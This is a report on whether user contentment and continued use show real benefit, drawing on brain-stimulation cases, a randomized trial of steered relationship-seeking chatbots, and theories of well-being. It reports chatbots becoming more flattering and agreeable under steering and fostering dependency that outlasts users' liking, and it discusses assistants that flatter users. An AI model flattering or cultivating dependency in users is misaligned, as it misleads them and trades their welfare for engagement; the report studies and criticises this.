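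On this account, a current can keep a person pressing without giving any pleasure. It increases wanting, which attaches to whatever the person is attending to at that moment, usually the button. The button becomes harder to resist, and the next press delivers more current. Berridge and Kringelbach suggest that something similar happens in addiction, when people feel compelled to take a drug they no longer much enjoy.

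The taste experiments show that wanting and liking can occur separately in rodents. They do not show how often this happens in people, and a rat's tongue movements indicate its immediate reaction to a taste, which may differ from what it feels. Researchers also disagree about how the electrodes work. Pallikaras and Shizgal (2022) argue in *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* that current mainly excites fibers that do not carry dopamine, and that these fibers and the dopamine neurons influence reward seeking by separate routes. If so, experiments on dopamine alone cannot determine what the electrodes did.

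Other evidence supports the idea that the electrodes drive seeking. Kesner, Calva and Ikemoto (2022), in *Seeking motivation and reward*, note that electrical stimulation that animals will work for also makes them explore and sniff, and pursue other rewards more vigorously. But seeking might be pleasant in itself. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, whose work Pallikaras and Shizgal discuss, thought the brain system behind seeking produced an eager anticipation of good things. A person could enjoy looking forward to each press even if the press itself was disappointing.

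### Did the current feel good?

Berridge and Kringelbach doubt that even the most famous cases of electrode stimulation in humans produced much pleasure. B-19's electrode aroused him and made him want sex, but it never brought him to orgasm or replaced sex, and nobody quoted him as saying that it felt nice. They interpret the case of Portenoy's patient similarly. In the clinic, she described erotic sensations mixed with anxiety and extreme thirst, and she never reached orgasm either. They suggest that both patients may have felt a strong urge to continue the stimulation while enjoying it little.

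This reading relies heavily on gaps in the record of what the patients said. In his summary, Heath reports that B-19 had "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth", and Moan and Heath add euphoria and relaxation. Portenoy and colleagues call their patient's reaction pleasurable. The absence of orgasm proves little, since people enjoy many things that do not lead to one. However, Heath and his colleagues had a reason to describe B-19's experience favorably, so their summaries are also weak evidence.

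Other patients have reported that stimulation felt good. José Delgado's book *Physical Control of the Mind* describes a man with narcolepsy who used a portable stimulator for 17 weeks. He most often chose a button connected to the septal region, and said it made him feel good, as if he were building up to an orgasm he could not reach. The book also describes 23 patients with schizophrenia who became more alert when that region was stimulated, sometimes with euphoria or pleasure. *Self-stimulatory behavior associated with deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (Morgan et al., 2006) reports "morphine-like" euphoria. Mind Hacks describes what appears to be the same case, a man who grew fond of the sensation he got by switching his stimulator on and off.

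Berridge and Kringelbach say that their doubts about the classic cases do not rule out that some electrodes have caused pleasure. They describe an amputee who felt deep pleasure, as well as relief from pain, when they stimulated his brain stem. The patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder who smiled and became euphoric during surgery is another likely example.

Patients did not always press for pleasure, though. Heath's own *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, a paper about two patients, concluded that people will stimulate some regions at a high rate for other reasons. This finding is better evidence than his reports of pleasure, because it went against his general view that the current produced intense pleasure.

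There is too little human evidence to say how often wanting and liking separated. It comes mostly from a few seriously ill people, and we know what they felt mainly from their doctors' brief summaries. Heath filmed some of his sessions, and the films might help, but Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* describes an unsuccessful request to Tulane in 2005 for permission to see them.

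The case of Portenoy's patient shows that continued use can accompany serious harm, whether or not the current gave her great pleasure. If it gave her little, her continued use was not even good evidence of pleasure.

### A trial of relationship-seeking chatbots

Assistants affect users through conversation, not electrodes in the brain, so any comparison between the two needs evidence from conversation. The best evidence comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere studied 3,534 British adults, in groups chosen to match the census by age, gender and race.

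The researchers used a steering vector to vary how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and a steering vector is another list, trained to push those numbers in a chosen direction. Adding it to an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, produced humor, simulated emotion, personal disclosures and signs of interest in the user. Subtracting it produced cold, formal replies. The researchers used strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. In a separate test with 297 people, perceived relationship-seeking rose steadily with the strength, with little loss of coherence.

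In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to one of five versions of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, with about 400 people per version. The researchers randomly assigned each person's version, their topic (either personal and emotional matters or British policy), and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had only one session, with the same three random assignments, and most answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

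#### Ratings fell while sadness rose

Participants rated the model from 0 to 100 after each conversation. Over the month, they found relationship-seeking models about 7 points more engaging and 5 points more likeable than relationship-avoiding ones, but no more helpful. Ratings peaked at a relationship-seeking strength of 0.5 and were lower at 1. Attachment, the wish for future AI companionship and the tendency to see the model as a friend also peaked at 0.5. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 had a strength of about 0.28.

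The warmer, relationship-seeking models lost much of their advantage over the month. Participants found them 11 points more engaging than the colder models in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Slightly more than half of this change came from higher ratings of the colder models. Ratings of the warmer models fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month. People did not come to dislike the warmer models, but ratings from the first conversation overstated how much more engaging they would be.

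Participants grew sadder about their conversations ending. Once a week they rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement rose by about 2 points a week on average across all models, and somewhat faster with the warmer ones (p = 0.045). It was also 6 points higher with relationship-seeking models. Participants felt less understood as the month went on, especially by the warmer models.

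Kirk and colleagues measure wanting by this sadness, but it differs from what Berridge and Kringelbach measured in rats. Sadness at a parting is closer to attachment than to an urge to press a lever. Reported sadness also rose mainly in the last week, when the conversations were about to end for good. Some participants may have agreed more strongly with the statement only because it now described a bigger loss.

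Two other measures avoid this problem. After a month, people who had used relationship-seeking models reported a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points out of 100 after adjustment for their initial intentions. A single session had no detectable effect a month later. At the very end, participants could leave at once or spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. The 44 percent who said goodbye had reported much more sadness. But the researchers found no significant difference in goodbyes between the two warmer versions and the two colder ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest model.

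The researchers also sorted people by whether their own liking and wanting had risen or fallen over the month:

| Liking over the month | Wanting over the month | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Rose | Fell | 13.8% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |

Kirk and colleagues regard the last group, who wanted the model more while liking it less, as showing signs of dependency. This is not a clinical diagnosis, and the group would include someone whose liking fell from 90 to 89 while their sadness rose slightly. Wanting rose for 68 percent of participants and liking fell for 41 percent. If these changes were unrelated, about 28 percent of participants would have shown both, but only 23 percent did, so liking and wanting still tended to move together.

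The comparison between versions is more informative because people were randomly assigned to them. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person joined this group. That implies shares of roughly 25 percent for relationship-seeking models and 21 percent for relationship-avoiding ones. The difference was larger between people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking model and people who discussed policy with a relationship-avoiding one, with one more person joining the group for every 11.

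#### No gain in psychosocial health

Before and after the month, participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social connection. The researchers combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. Relationship-seeking models had no detectable effect on either score. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so a practically meaningful benefit over four weeks is unlikely. People felt better immediately after talking to the warmer models, but this effect shrank over the month.

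This result compares warmer models with colder ones. It cannot show whether using any of them was better than using none, because the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to use no model. The closest comparison is with the people who had only one session, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the studies either, and people willing to take part every weekday for a month may differ from people who sign up for one session.

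| Comparison | Random assignment? | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding model | Yes | Higher ratings for engagement and likeability, more sadness at the end, no difference in helpfulness or psychosocial health |
| Emotional or policy topics | Yes | More reliance on the model, lower helpfulness ratings, slightly worse emotional health |
| Memory or no memory | Yes | Little effect on most outcomes |
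| A month of conversations or a single session | No | About twice the odds of saying goodbye, stronger wish for AI companionship, better emotional health only after policy conversations |
| More or less sadness at the end | No | Stronger wish for AI companionship among sadder people |

The topic of conversation produced a clearer conflict between use and benefit than the model's warmth did. People who discussed their emotions relied on the model more than the policy group did, by 7 points in the first week and 10 points in the fourth. Reliance here means wanting to discuss problems with the model between sessions or acting on what it told them. But over the month they rated the model about 4 points less helpful, and they ended with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations). A company that tracked only how often people wanted to consult its assistant would have favored the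 emotional conversations.

The trial has limits as a test of continued use. Kirk and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with bonuses for completing each week, so the 91 percent retention on the last day, among those who started, does not show how many would have stayed without pay. The steering also changed how often the model flattered or agreed with users, as well as its warmth. In tests of the model, flattering or agreeable answers rose from 37 percent at a steering strength of −1.5 to 89 percent at 1.5, though the trial used a narrower range of strengths. Participants may therefore have been reacting partly to agreement.

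Four weeks may also be too short for benefits or harms to appear. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters, for about a year on average. It found that sustained companionship use predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. But the study did not randomly assign people to use a companion, so those whose friendships were already fading may have been more likely to keep using one. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey.

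### When staying is evidence of benefit

Continued use shows that a person wants to go on, or at least does not want to stop strongly enough to act on it. If leaving is easy, continued use is good evidence that they do not find the experience very unpleasant. Its value as evidence of benefit depends on why people leave.

Suppose 1,000 people use an assistant for help in disputes with their landlords, and it helps half of them. Most of those it helps settle their disputes and no longer need it, so only 30 percent of them are still using it three months later. Of the people it does not help, 60 percent are still in a dispute and still asking for advice. Only 150 of the 450 remaining users were helped, compared with 350 of the 550 who left, so in this case the company would do better to count departures as successes than continued use.

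For a service whose benefits depend on regular practice, such as language lessons, continued use may be evidence of benefit, because people who are learning have more reason to return than people who are not. But this holds only while lack of progress makes people leave. If the company adds daily reminders and a friendly character whom users feel guilty about abandoning, people who are learning nothing may stay too. Once they are as likely to stay as everyone else, continued use is no longer evidence of learning.

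Distress at losing access is also ambiguous evidence of benefit. People protest when they lose a useful medicine or a good friend, but B-19 also protested when he lost his stimulation button. Patients' requests for stronger stimulation are ambiguous in the same way, as are drops in live users' ratings after a company changes a chatbot's personality.

Efforts to cut down are better evidence of what people want than hours of use. A person who sets a time limit on an app, deletes it and reinstalls it the next day, or asks a relative to hide the device is using the app more than they would like. They may still benefit from some of that use, but their hours overstate how much they value it. A company that trained its assistant to increase those hours would be working against a preference the user had clearly expressed.

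## Whether induced contentment is itself a benefit

Contentment may itself be the benefit, although this report has so far treated induced satisfaction as satisfaction without benefit. If a life goes well exactly to the extent that the person is content, a system that makes people content has helped them, whether by flattering them or by recovering a lost deposit. The company whose users grew more content over a year, while their health, debts and friendships stayed the same, would have achieved its aim.

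The objection has five steps:

1. The system makes the user content.
2. A person's life goes well to the extent that the person is content, whatever produced the contentment.
3. So the system has benefited the user.
4. The user's high rating shows that he is content.
5. So his high rating is evidence of benefit.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, which philosophers dispute. Derek Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984) sorts theories of a good life into three kinds. Hedonists think the best life is the happiest one. Desire theorists think it is the one that best fulfills the person's desires. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. L. W. Sumner later proposed that well-being is satisfaction with one's life, provided that the satisfaction is informed and autonomous. Only hedonists accept something close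 to step 2 as it stands.

### Two patients who asked to stay happy

Damiaan Denys, a psychiatrist who pioneered deep brain stimulation for psychiatric disorders, told a Dutch newspaper about a young woman his team had treated for OCD. Her compulsions did not ease right after the operation, but at certain stimulator settings she suddenly felt very happy. She asked him to leave the stimulator as it was because she finally felt well. Denys replied that his job was to rid her of her complaints, not to make her happy, and switched it off.

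He feared that doctors who acted otherwise would end up dispensing happiness instead of relieving suffering. This is a view about what doctors should do, and it could be right even if the current had made the woman better off.

The medical ethicist Maartje Schermer doubted that the goals of medicine could settle the case. Making the woman happy without easing her compulsions falls outside medicine if health means normal functioning. But if health means being able to achieve one's most important goals, and happiness is one of hers, the current may have made her healthier. Schermer thought the scarcity of surgical skill and doctors' lack of expertise about how people should live were better reasons to refuse.

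Schermer mostly sided with Denys on whether the woman was better off. The current caused her happiness, but she had no reason to be happy, since nothing in her situation had improved. If her compulsions still kept her from working or having close relationships, her life had arguably not improved, however much better she felt.

But Schermer made an important concession. Without the current, the woman might have been disabled, anxious and depressed. If she knew where her good mood came from, knew that her compulsions remained, and still judged that her life went better with the current, Schermer thought we would have to accept that it did. Once doctors had tried everything else, it would be paternalistic to make such a patient go on suffering because her happiness was artificial. (Whether a judgment made under stimulation is the patient's own is a separate problem.)

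There is also a medical reason to question the refusal. OCD responds slowly to stimulation, so doctors would expect compulsions to be unchanged right after surgery even with a setting that was going to work. Denys's team may have had other reasons to think it had not found the right setting, but judging by what he told the newspaper, the woman's happiness, like laughter in other patients, might have been an early sign of recovery.

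Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes a second refusal. A 33-year-old German man with severe OCD and generalized anxiety had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, and they had controlled his symptoms fairly well. When he came to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his well-being and anxiety from 1 to 10 at each.

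| Voltage | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | About normal | About normal |
| 4 | 10 | None |
| 5 | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts the man smiled hugely and compared the feeling to being high on drugs. He and Synofzik agreed on 3 volts, which would also make the $5,000 battery last longer. The next day, before going home, the man asked for a higher voltage because he felt he needed to be a little happier in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, explaining that permanent rapture might be unhealthy and that moods should have room to rise and fall so that good events can feel good.

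That reason has some force even for a hedonist. A man whose well-being is always 10 out of 10 cannot feel better when something good happens, so he loses one of his guides to what is worth doing. Berridge and Kringelbach's *Building a neuroscience of pleasure and well-being* cites evidence that people who rate their mood above 8 may achieve less, as measured by wealth, education and political participation, than people who are slightly less happy. But this evidence compares different people, so it does not show what happens when a doctor turns up one man's voltage.

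Synofzik and two colleagues later wrote that doctors need not exceed established therapeutic levels just because a patient wants it, any more than patients decide how to set a pacemaker. Lone Frank, who tells the story in Nautilus, objects that few people understand how to regulate a heartbeat, but everyone is an expert on their own mood. Anxiety was also part of this man's illness, and he reported none at 4 volts. He was happier and had fewer symptoms at the same setting, so the refusal could not rest on Denys's distinction between the two.

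The case for caution is that the test showed little. One volt above the setting that the man rated 10, his anxiety rose to 7, almost as high as at 1 volt. All his ratings came from one short session, and in earlier patients the smiles that stimulation produced had faded within months. The neurologist Helen Mayberg, who treats depression by stimulating a different region, told Frank that stimulating the reward system would produce people "who demand more and more current." The psychiatrist Thomas Schläpfer, who does stimulate part of that system, answered that his patients had never become hypomanic, and that too much current at worst made them feel as if they had drunk too much coffee. *Elevated Mood States in Patients With Parkinson’s Disease* reports elevated mood in 9 of 82 patients who received stimulation elsewhere in the brain, though such episodes rarely meet the criteria for mania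 or hypomania.

Synofzik and his colleagues did not think it inherently wrong to raise happiness this way. They objected that nobody had shown that it benefits people, while the system cost about $20,000 and the operation and hospital care another $50,000 to $100,000. But this patient already had the implant, so the extra expense was mainly a battery that ran down sooner. A few supervised weeks at a slightly higher voltage would have provided some of the missing evidence. Instead, he soon stopped coming to his checkups, and his doctors never learned how he fared.

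### The experience machine

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. On this view, Denys's patient was better off while the current was on, unless it would have later deprived her of more pleasure than it gave her.

The best-known argument against hedonism comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In 1974 he asked readers to imagine neuropsychologists who could stimulate a person's brain so that he seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while he was floating in a tank with electrodes on his head. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives Nozick's 1989 version, which closes some loopholes. The person enters the machine for life and forgets doing so, and friendly beings from another galaxy offer everyone a machine, so nobody has to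 stay outside to help others.

If only pleasure matters to how well a life goes, Nozick's experience machine offers a better life. Yet most people say they would refuse it. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave the 1974 scenario to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them preferred reality. Preferring something does not prove that it is good for anyone, but many philosophers thought the best explanation for so many refusals was that contact with reality is valuable in itself.

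#### Reversing the choice

Felipe De Brigard, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, tested another explanation, that people prefer whatever life they already have. He told participants that they had been living in a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54 percent chose reality when he gave no details of their real life. When real life was in a maximum-security prison, 13 percent did, and when it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, only 50 percent did.

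Psychologists call an irrational preference for things as they are status-quo bias. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, illustrates it with an experiment in which researchers randomly gave students a mug or a chocolate bar, and only about 10 percent accepted an offer to swap. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still cites this bias, along with risk aversion, as an explanation for people's reluctance to enter the experience machine.

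The experiment has weaknesses, however. Only 24 people answered the prison version, and a wish to avoid prison is weak evidence about the value of reality. People who left the machine would also lose everyone they knew, so someone who stays for the sake of friends, even simulated ones, may be acting on more than inertia.

Weijers therefore designed a scenario in which neither option was the status quo. A stranger called Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, which gave him nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences. He must now choose one permanently, and will not remember choosing. When asked what would be best for Boris, about 55 percent of 77 students chose the machine, compared with the 16 percent who chose it for themselves in Nozick's scenario.

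Status-quo bias probably explains less than half of that difference. In an earlier version of the experiment, 60 percent of students recommended the machine when Boris had already spent half his life in one, and 48 percent did when he had not. Those 12 points are less than a third of the almost 40-point gap between Nozick's scenario and the later Boris scenario. Choosing for a stranger also made the machine more attractive, as did other changes to the story. Weijers concluded that his scenario provided no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experience matters.

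#### Holding pleasure equal

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, replied that a person can value reality and still recommend the machine to Boris, because it offers him so much more pleasure. De Brigard's results are consistent with this, since more people chose reality when it meant a life in Monaco than when it meant prison. When Rowland rewrote the scenario so that Boris would be equally happy either way, 73 of 81 people chose reality for him.

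The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this result badly flawed because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland also asked them to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said that the choice made no difference. A stronger criticism is that when two lives are equally pleasant, even a slight chance that reality matters is reason enough to choose the real one, since doing so sacrifices no pleasure. Rowland's result suggests that people give reality some weight, but it could be very little. For many of Weijers's students, it was evidently less than the weight they gave to a much more enjoyable life.

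A pill that gives pleasure without replacing the world the person perceives is a more useful comparison for judging brain stimulation than the better-known experience machine. *Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018) reports that 29 percent of participants who considered the machine would use it, while 53 percent of those who considered the pill would take it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the pill raises a different question, whether feelings should fit a person's situation. Denys's patient raises the same question, because she knew where she was and what she suffered from, but her happiness fit neither. People seem about evenly divided on this question, so Schermer's view that happiness needs a reason is not generally shared.

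These surveys neither refute nor establish hedonism, and a company that wants to treat induced contentment as a benefit cannot assume that its users would agree.

### Desires that a system creates

Desire theories give a clearer reason to reject step 2. On these theories, a life goes well when the things a person wants happen, and Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) stresses that the feeling of having a desire satisfied is not what counts. If a man wants his deposit back, an assistant does not satisfy that desire by making him feel that the dispute went well. Parfit's example is someone who strongly wants other people not to deceive him, and whose life goes worse if they do, even if he never finds out.

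A system might also change what people want. Parfit imagines that someone injects you with an addictive drug. From then on, you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, but going without for an hour would be very painful. You have an unlimited supply, so you satisfy the desire at once and spend the rest of the day as you always did.

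The simplest desire theories add up a person's fulfilled desires, weighted by strength, and subtract the frustrated ones. Suppose someone has addicted you to a drug. Each morning you have a desire for it with a strength of 9, which is fulfilled, and your frustrated wish to be free of the addiction has a strength of 2. Each day then adds 7 points to your life, or 2,555 points a year, so on this theory the person who addicted you has greatly benefited you. Parfit found this implausible, since you never wanted the addiction, regret it afterwards and get no pleasure from it.

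A desire can matter to a person's welfare even if he would rather not have it. A person in agony would rather not have his intense desire for the pain to stop, but if that desire did not count, the agony would not be bad for him. Parfit preferred to count only global preferences, which concern a whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. If you were asked about a drug addiction as a whole, you would say that you would rather be without it. On this view, your desire for the drug each morning does not count separately, because you have already taken it into account.

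Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, doubts that Parfit's drug case is possible, because if you strongly want an injection, notice that you are getting it and still want it while it happens, you would surely enjoy it. The drug would then be like a morning coffee that a friend introduced you to, and wanting to be free of it might be no wiser than a guilty aversion to a harmless pleasure. But if wanting can persist without liking, as experiments on rats suggest, the case may be possible.

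Heathwood's own example is harder for desire theorists. A billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, and you may never go back. A "complacency pill" will gradually make you want all of them and stop missing your old life. Your new life will fulfill far more of your desires than your old one would have. Heathwood would turn the offer down, but he accepts that the new life would be better for him. By the same reasoning, an assistant that replaced its users' ambitions with ones it could easily satisfy would benefit them.

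He accepts this because judging every possible life by the desires a person has now leads to other absurdities. It would imply, for instance, that a new cuisine cannot be better for you than your usual dinner if you have no desire to try it, even if you would love it once you tried it. Parfit makes a related point about regret. If he stays home to read *King Lear* instead of going to a party and never regrets it, that does not show that he had the better evening, because he might never have regretted the party either. He would have to compare how glad he was to have stayed home with how glad he would have been to have gone.

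The same problem affects ratings. A user who is glad every day that he subscribed to an assistant might have been at least as glad without it, but he can't rate that alternative because he never experienced it.

### Objective goods and informed satisfaction

Parfit's list of things that might be good for people regardless of their desires includes knowledge, rational activity, developing one's abilities and being a good parent. The bad things include being deceived and being manipulated. On such a theory, flattery that misleads a user harms him in one respect, even if he enjoys it and would not mind learning that it was misleading. The list can also include pleasure, in which case Denys's patient gained one good thing but still lacked others.

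Parfit also considered a composite theory, on which pleasure and the other goods have little or no value apart from each other. The best life would contain knowledge, love and worthwhile activity that the person strongly wants. Happiness produced by an electrical current and unconnected to anything else in the person's life would then be worth little, though it could still help someone to start living. Mayberg describes a patient who went home after her operation for depression and waited to feel intoxicated. Mayberg had to explain that this feeling would not come, and that the patient herself would have to find something to replace the symptoms the treatment had reduced.

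It is hard to decide what belongs on the list of things that benefit people. If a company decided this for its users, it could dismiss their happiness as worthless or claim to be helping them even while they were miserable.

Sumner's theory leaves the decision largely to the person. Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, explains it with a standard example. A businessman dies believing his family loves him, his community respects him and his company is thriving. In fact, his wife was unfaithful, his children were nice to him so they could borrow the car, his neighbors wanted his donations, and his partner was embezzling. A hedonist has to say his life went very well. For Sumner, the man's satisfaction does not count as it stands, because it rested on false beliefs about things that mattered to him.

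If the businessman had learned the truth, Sumner would have let him judge his own life. He might have decided that it had been a farce, or that it had been great anyway. Sumner also requires satisfaction to be autonomous, so he does not take at face value the contentment of a beggar or a dominated housewife whose circumstances have taught them to expect very little.

Schermer reached her concession about Denys's patient by applying Sumner's theory. She doubted that the woman would judge her life improved after taking full account of her compulsions, but under the theory a doctor cannot make that judgment for her. Similarly, if a user knows that an AI assistant flatters him, that his debts have not shrunk and that he sees less of his friends, and he still judges by his own standards that his life is going better, the theory implies that it probably is.

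Petersen doubts that false beliefs always cancel an experience's value. Suppose a stranger points a gun at a man's head, counts to ten and walks away. The gun is a toy, but the man does not know that and has never felt worse. If only informed experiences affect well-being, those ten seconds were not bad for him, which is hard to believe. If terror can be bad for a person while it lasts even when it rests on a mistake, happiness can presumably be good for him in the same way.

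*Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* makes a different criticism. Any theory like Sumner's has to separate flawed attitudes from sound ones, and this is hard to do while leaving the final word to the person who holds them.

### What evidence each theory calls for

The theories disagree about step 2, but on all of them a single high rating leaves out something essential.

| Theory | Is induced contentment a benefit? | What a high rating does not reveal |
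|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Yes, as far as it is pleasant | How much pleasure the user has over his life, and how much he would have had otherwise |
| Desire theory, adding up all desires | Only if he wants to feel content, or if the system gives him new desires and fulfills them | Whether the things he wanted happened |
| Desire theory, global preferences only | Only if he prefers a life of that kind | Whether he would choose that life over the alternative |
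| Objective list | At most in part | Whether he gained or lost knowledge, friends or abilities, and whether the system deceived him |
| Sumner's theory | Yes, if he is satisfied with his life, knows the relevant facts and judges by values of his own | What he knows and where his standards came from |

Sumner's theory at least suits a common survey question. According to the Happier Lives Institute, researchers typically measure life satisfaction by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives overall, from 0 to 10. The company's monthly question to its users is close to this, much closer than a thumbs-up after one conversation.

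A hedonist who accepts every step up to step 3 still has to show that the pleasure was not outweighed. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures mainly by their intensity and duration, and a momentary rating captures at most the intensity. Suppose the man in Tübingen would have rated his well-being 6 in every week of the following year at 3 volts. At 4 volts, he would have rated it 10 for four weeks and then, as the effect wore off, 5 for the rest of the year. His weekly ratings would total 312 at 3 volts and 280 at 4. The higher voltage would have been better for him over the year only if the 10 had lasted at least eleven weeks.

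One remedy, which Berridge and Kringelbach credit to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, is to ask people repeatedly, as they go about their daily lives, how they feel right now. An assistant that asks only at the end of a conversation measures how users feel when its influence is likely to be strongest. Suppose a user feels like an 8 during half an hour of conversation and like a 5 for his other fifteen and a half waking hours, because he has stopped seeing his friends. His average for the day is about 5.1. If he would have averaged 6 without the assistant, it has made him worse off by the hedonist's own standard, even though he truthfully answered 8 whenever it asked.

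## Whose judgment counts when the evaluator has been changed

A 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease had lived with electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus for three years when the stimulation made him manic. *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), by the psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and three colleagues, describes how he behaved chaotically, became megalomaniac, ran up serious debts and lost the capacity to make decisions. A mood stabilizer did not help. When his doctors adjusted the current, his mood, insight and judgment returned to normal, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed. In the end, no setting left him both lucid and mobile. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, add that the margin between mania and immobility had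 narrowed as the disease progressed.

The patient could live in a nursing home without stimulation, bedridden but with a clear mind, or on a long-stay psychiatric ward with it, manic but able to move and manage everyday tasks. His doctors asked him to choose while the stimulation was off, because they judged him competent to decide in that state. He chose stimulation and the ward, and they had him legally committed, as he wished.

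The patient's choice is easier to trust than any satisfaction he expressed later. If the ward's staff had asked him a month afterward how content he was, he might have given the highest rating, but mania can make people pleased with almost anything. The same difficulty arises whenever a system changes the person who rates it. A company may find that long-standing users are delighted with its assistant, although they would once have been appalled at how they now spend their evenings. The company needs a reason to trust their current judgment over their earlier one, or the reverse. Anyone who accepts Sumner's theory, which counts satisfaction only if it is autonomous, needs such a reason too.

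### What makes a judgment someone's own

Philosophers usually approach this problem through the idea of authenticity. A feeling, value or choice is authentic if it is the person's own, but philosophers disagree about what makes it so. Some think people discover their true selves, and others think people create them.

David DeGrazia's account of authenticity, as Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017) summarize it in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, relies on what people endorse. When people remake themselves, the result is authentic if they are honest about it, choose the change because they prefer it, identify with that preference and want to have it, and do not identify with it mainly because of influences they would find alienating on careful reflection. A man whose implant has made him bolder could therefore be authentically bold if he knows the implant did it, thinks this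 over carefully and is still glad.

On DeGrazia's account, the Parkinson's patient's choice of treatment was plausibly his own, but many of the wishes he had under treatment were not. While manic, he had lost the insight that careful reflection requires, so his approval then would not pass this test. Without stimulation he could reflect, and he accepted mania in order to be able to move. That does not mean he identified with the megalomania or the spending.

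Approval given before a change cannot have been caused by it, but the person may not know enough about what they are approving. In *No going back?*, Pugh (2019) applies the philosopher Laurie Paul's idea of a transformative experience, one that is radically new to a person and also changes them fundamentally. Nobody can know beforehand what such an experience will be like, so it is unclear how anyone could give fully informed consent to it. The experience may also change the values on which the person based the decision.

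Pugh argues that being able to switch the current off partly solves this problem. The Parkinson's patient had already lived with both mania and severe immobility when he decided, so he knew far more about his options than most people who consent to brain surgery. A new user of an AI companion knows much less about what a year with it will be like. But even the patient's approval might not have lasted, and after two years on the ward, his doctors might have had to reduce the stimulation to find out whether he regretted his choice.

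Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu prefer to look at a person's values over time. They follow the philosopher Laura Waddell Ekstrom in identifying the true self with the values and rational beliefs that fit together. These tend to last because the person has reasons for them, can defend them and feels comfortable owning them. People can still change radically, but an authentic change has to make sense in light of some value they keep. In *A Christmas Carol*, the ghosts can persuade Scrooge to stop being a miser because they show him that he will die alone and despised, which he already thinks is a bad way to die.

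By this standard, even a change that electrical brain stimulation produces directly can be authentic. A woman with anorexia might consent to stimulation because she wants to stop caring so much about being thin. If it works, she can make sense of the change as the one she wanted when she consented.

Pugh and colleagues also distinguish changes in traits from changes in values. A 70-year-old man developed hypersexuality under stimulation for Parkinson's disease. Once his urges were satisfied, he was himself again and had to face being unable to control them. Because he still disapproved of the urges, he could weigh them against the relief the treatment gave him. If stimulation instead makes a patient apathetic, and she wants to continue only because she no longer cares about the apathy, her preference is much weaker evidence that she should. Similarly, a user who regrets his attachment to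 an assistant can still judge whether it is worth having, but a user who has stopped caring about everything it displaced may not be able to.

To apply this account to the patient who chose the ward, his doctors would have needed to know what he had valued before. His choice fit his character if he had always cared most about being active and independent, but if he had cared most about his good judgment, they would have had more reason to ask why he was giving it up.

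Sven Nyholm and Elizabeth O'Neill propose a rival account, on which authenticity does not depend on a person's past. Their example is a woman who has had severe OCD for years. More obsessions and compulsions would fit her life story best, but she might be more truly herself without them. Pugh and colleagues reply that she may have disliked her compulsions all along, so considering her values over time need not favor the illness. They also argue that if only present values count, we have no way to check whether those values are authentic.

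When a patient moves between two mindsets, Nyholm and O'Neill suggest favoring the one whose values most people would regard as reasonable, even if those people do not share them. This test would presumably rule out the Parkinson's patient's megalomania and favor the choice he made while off stimulation. But it makes whether a value is someone's own depend on what other people think of it. Pugh and colleagues warn that doctors could use the test to impose what they think is good for a patient while claiming to respect the patient's autonomy. A company could use it the same way on users whose way of life it found odd.

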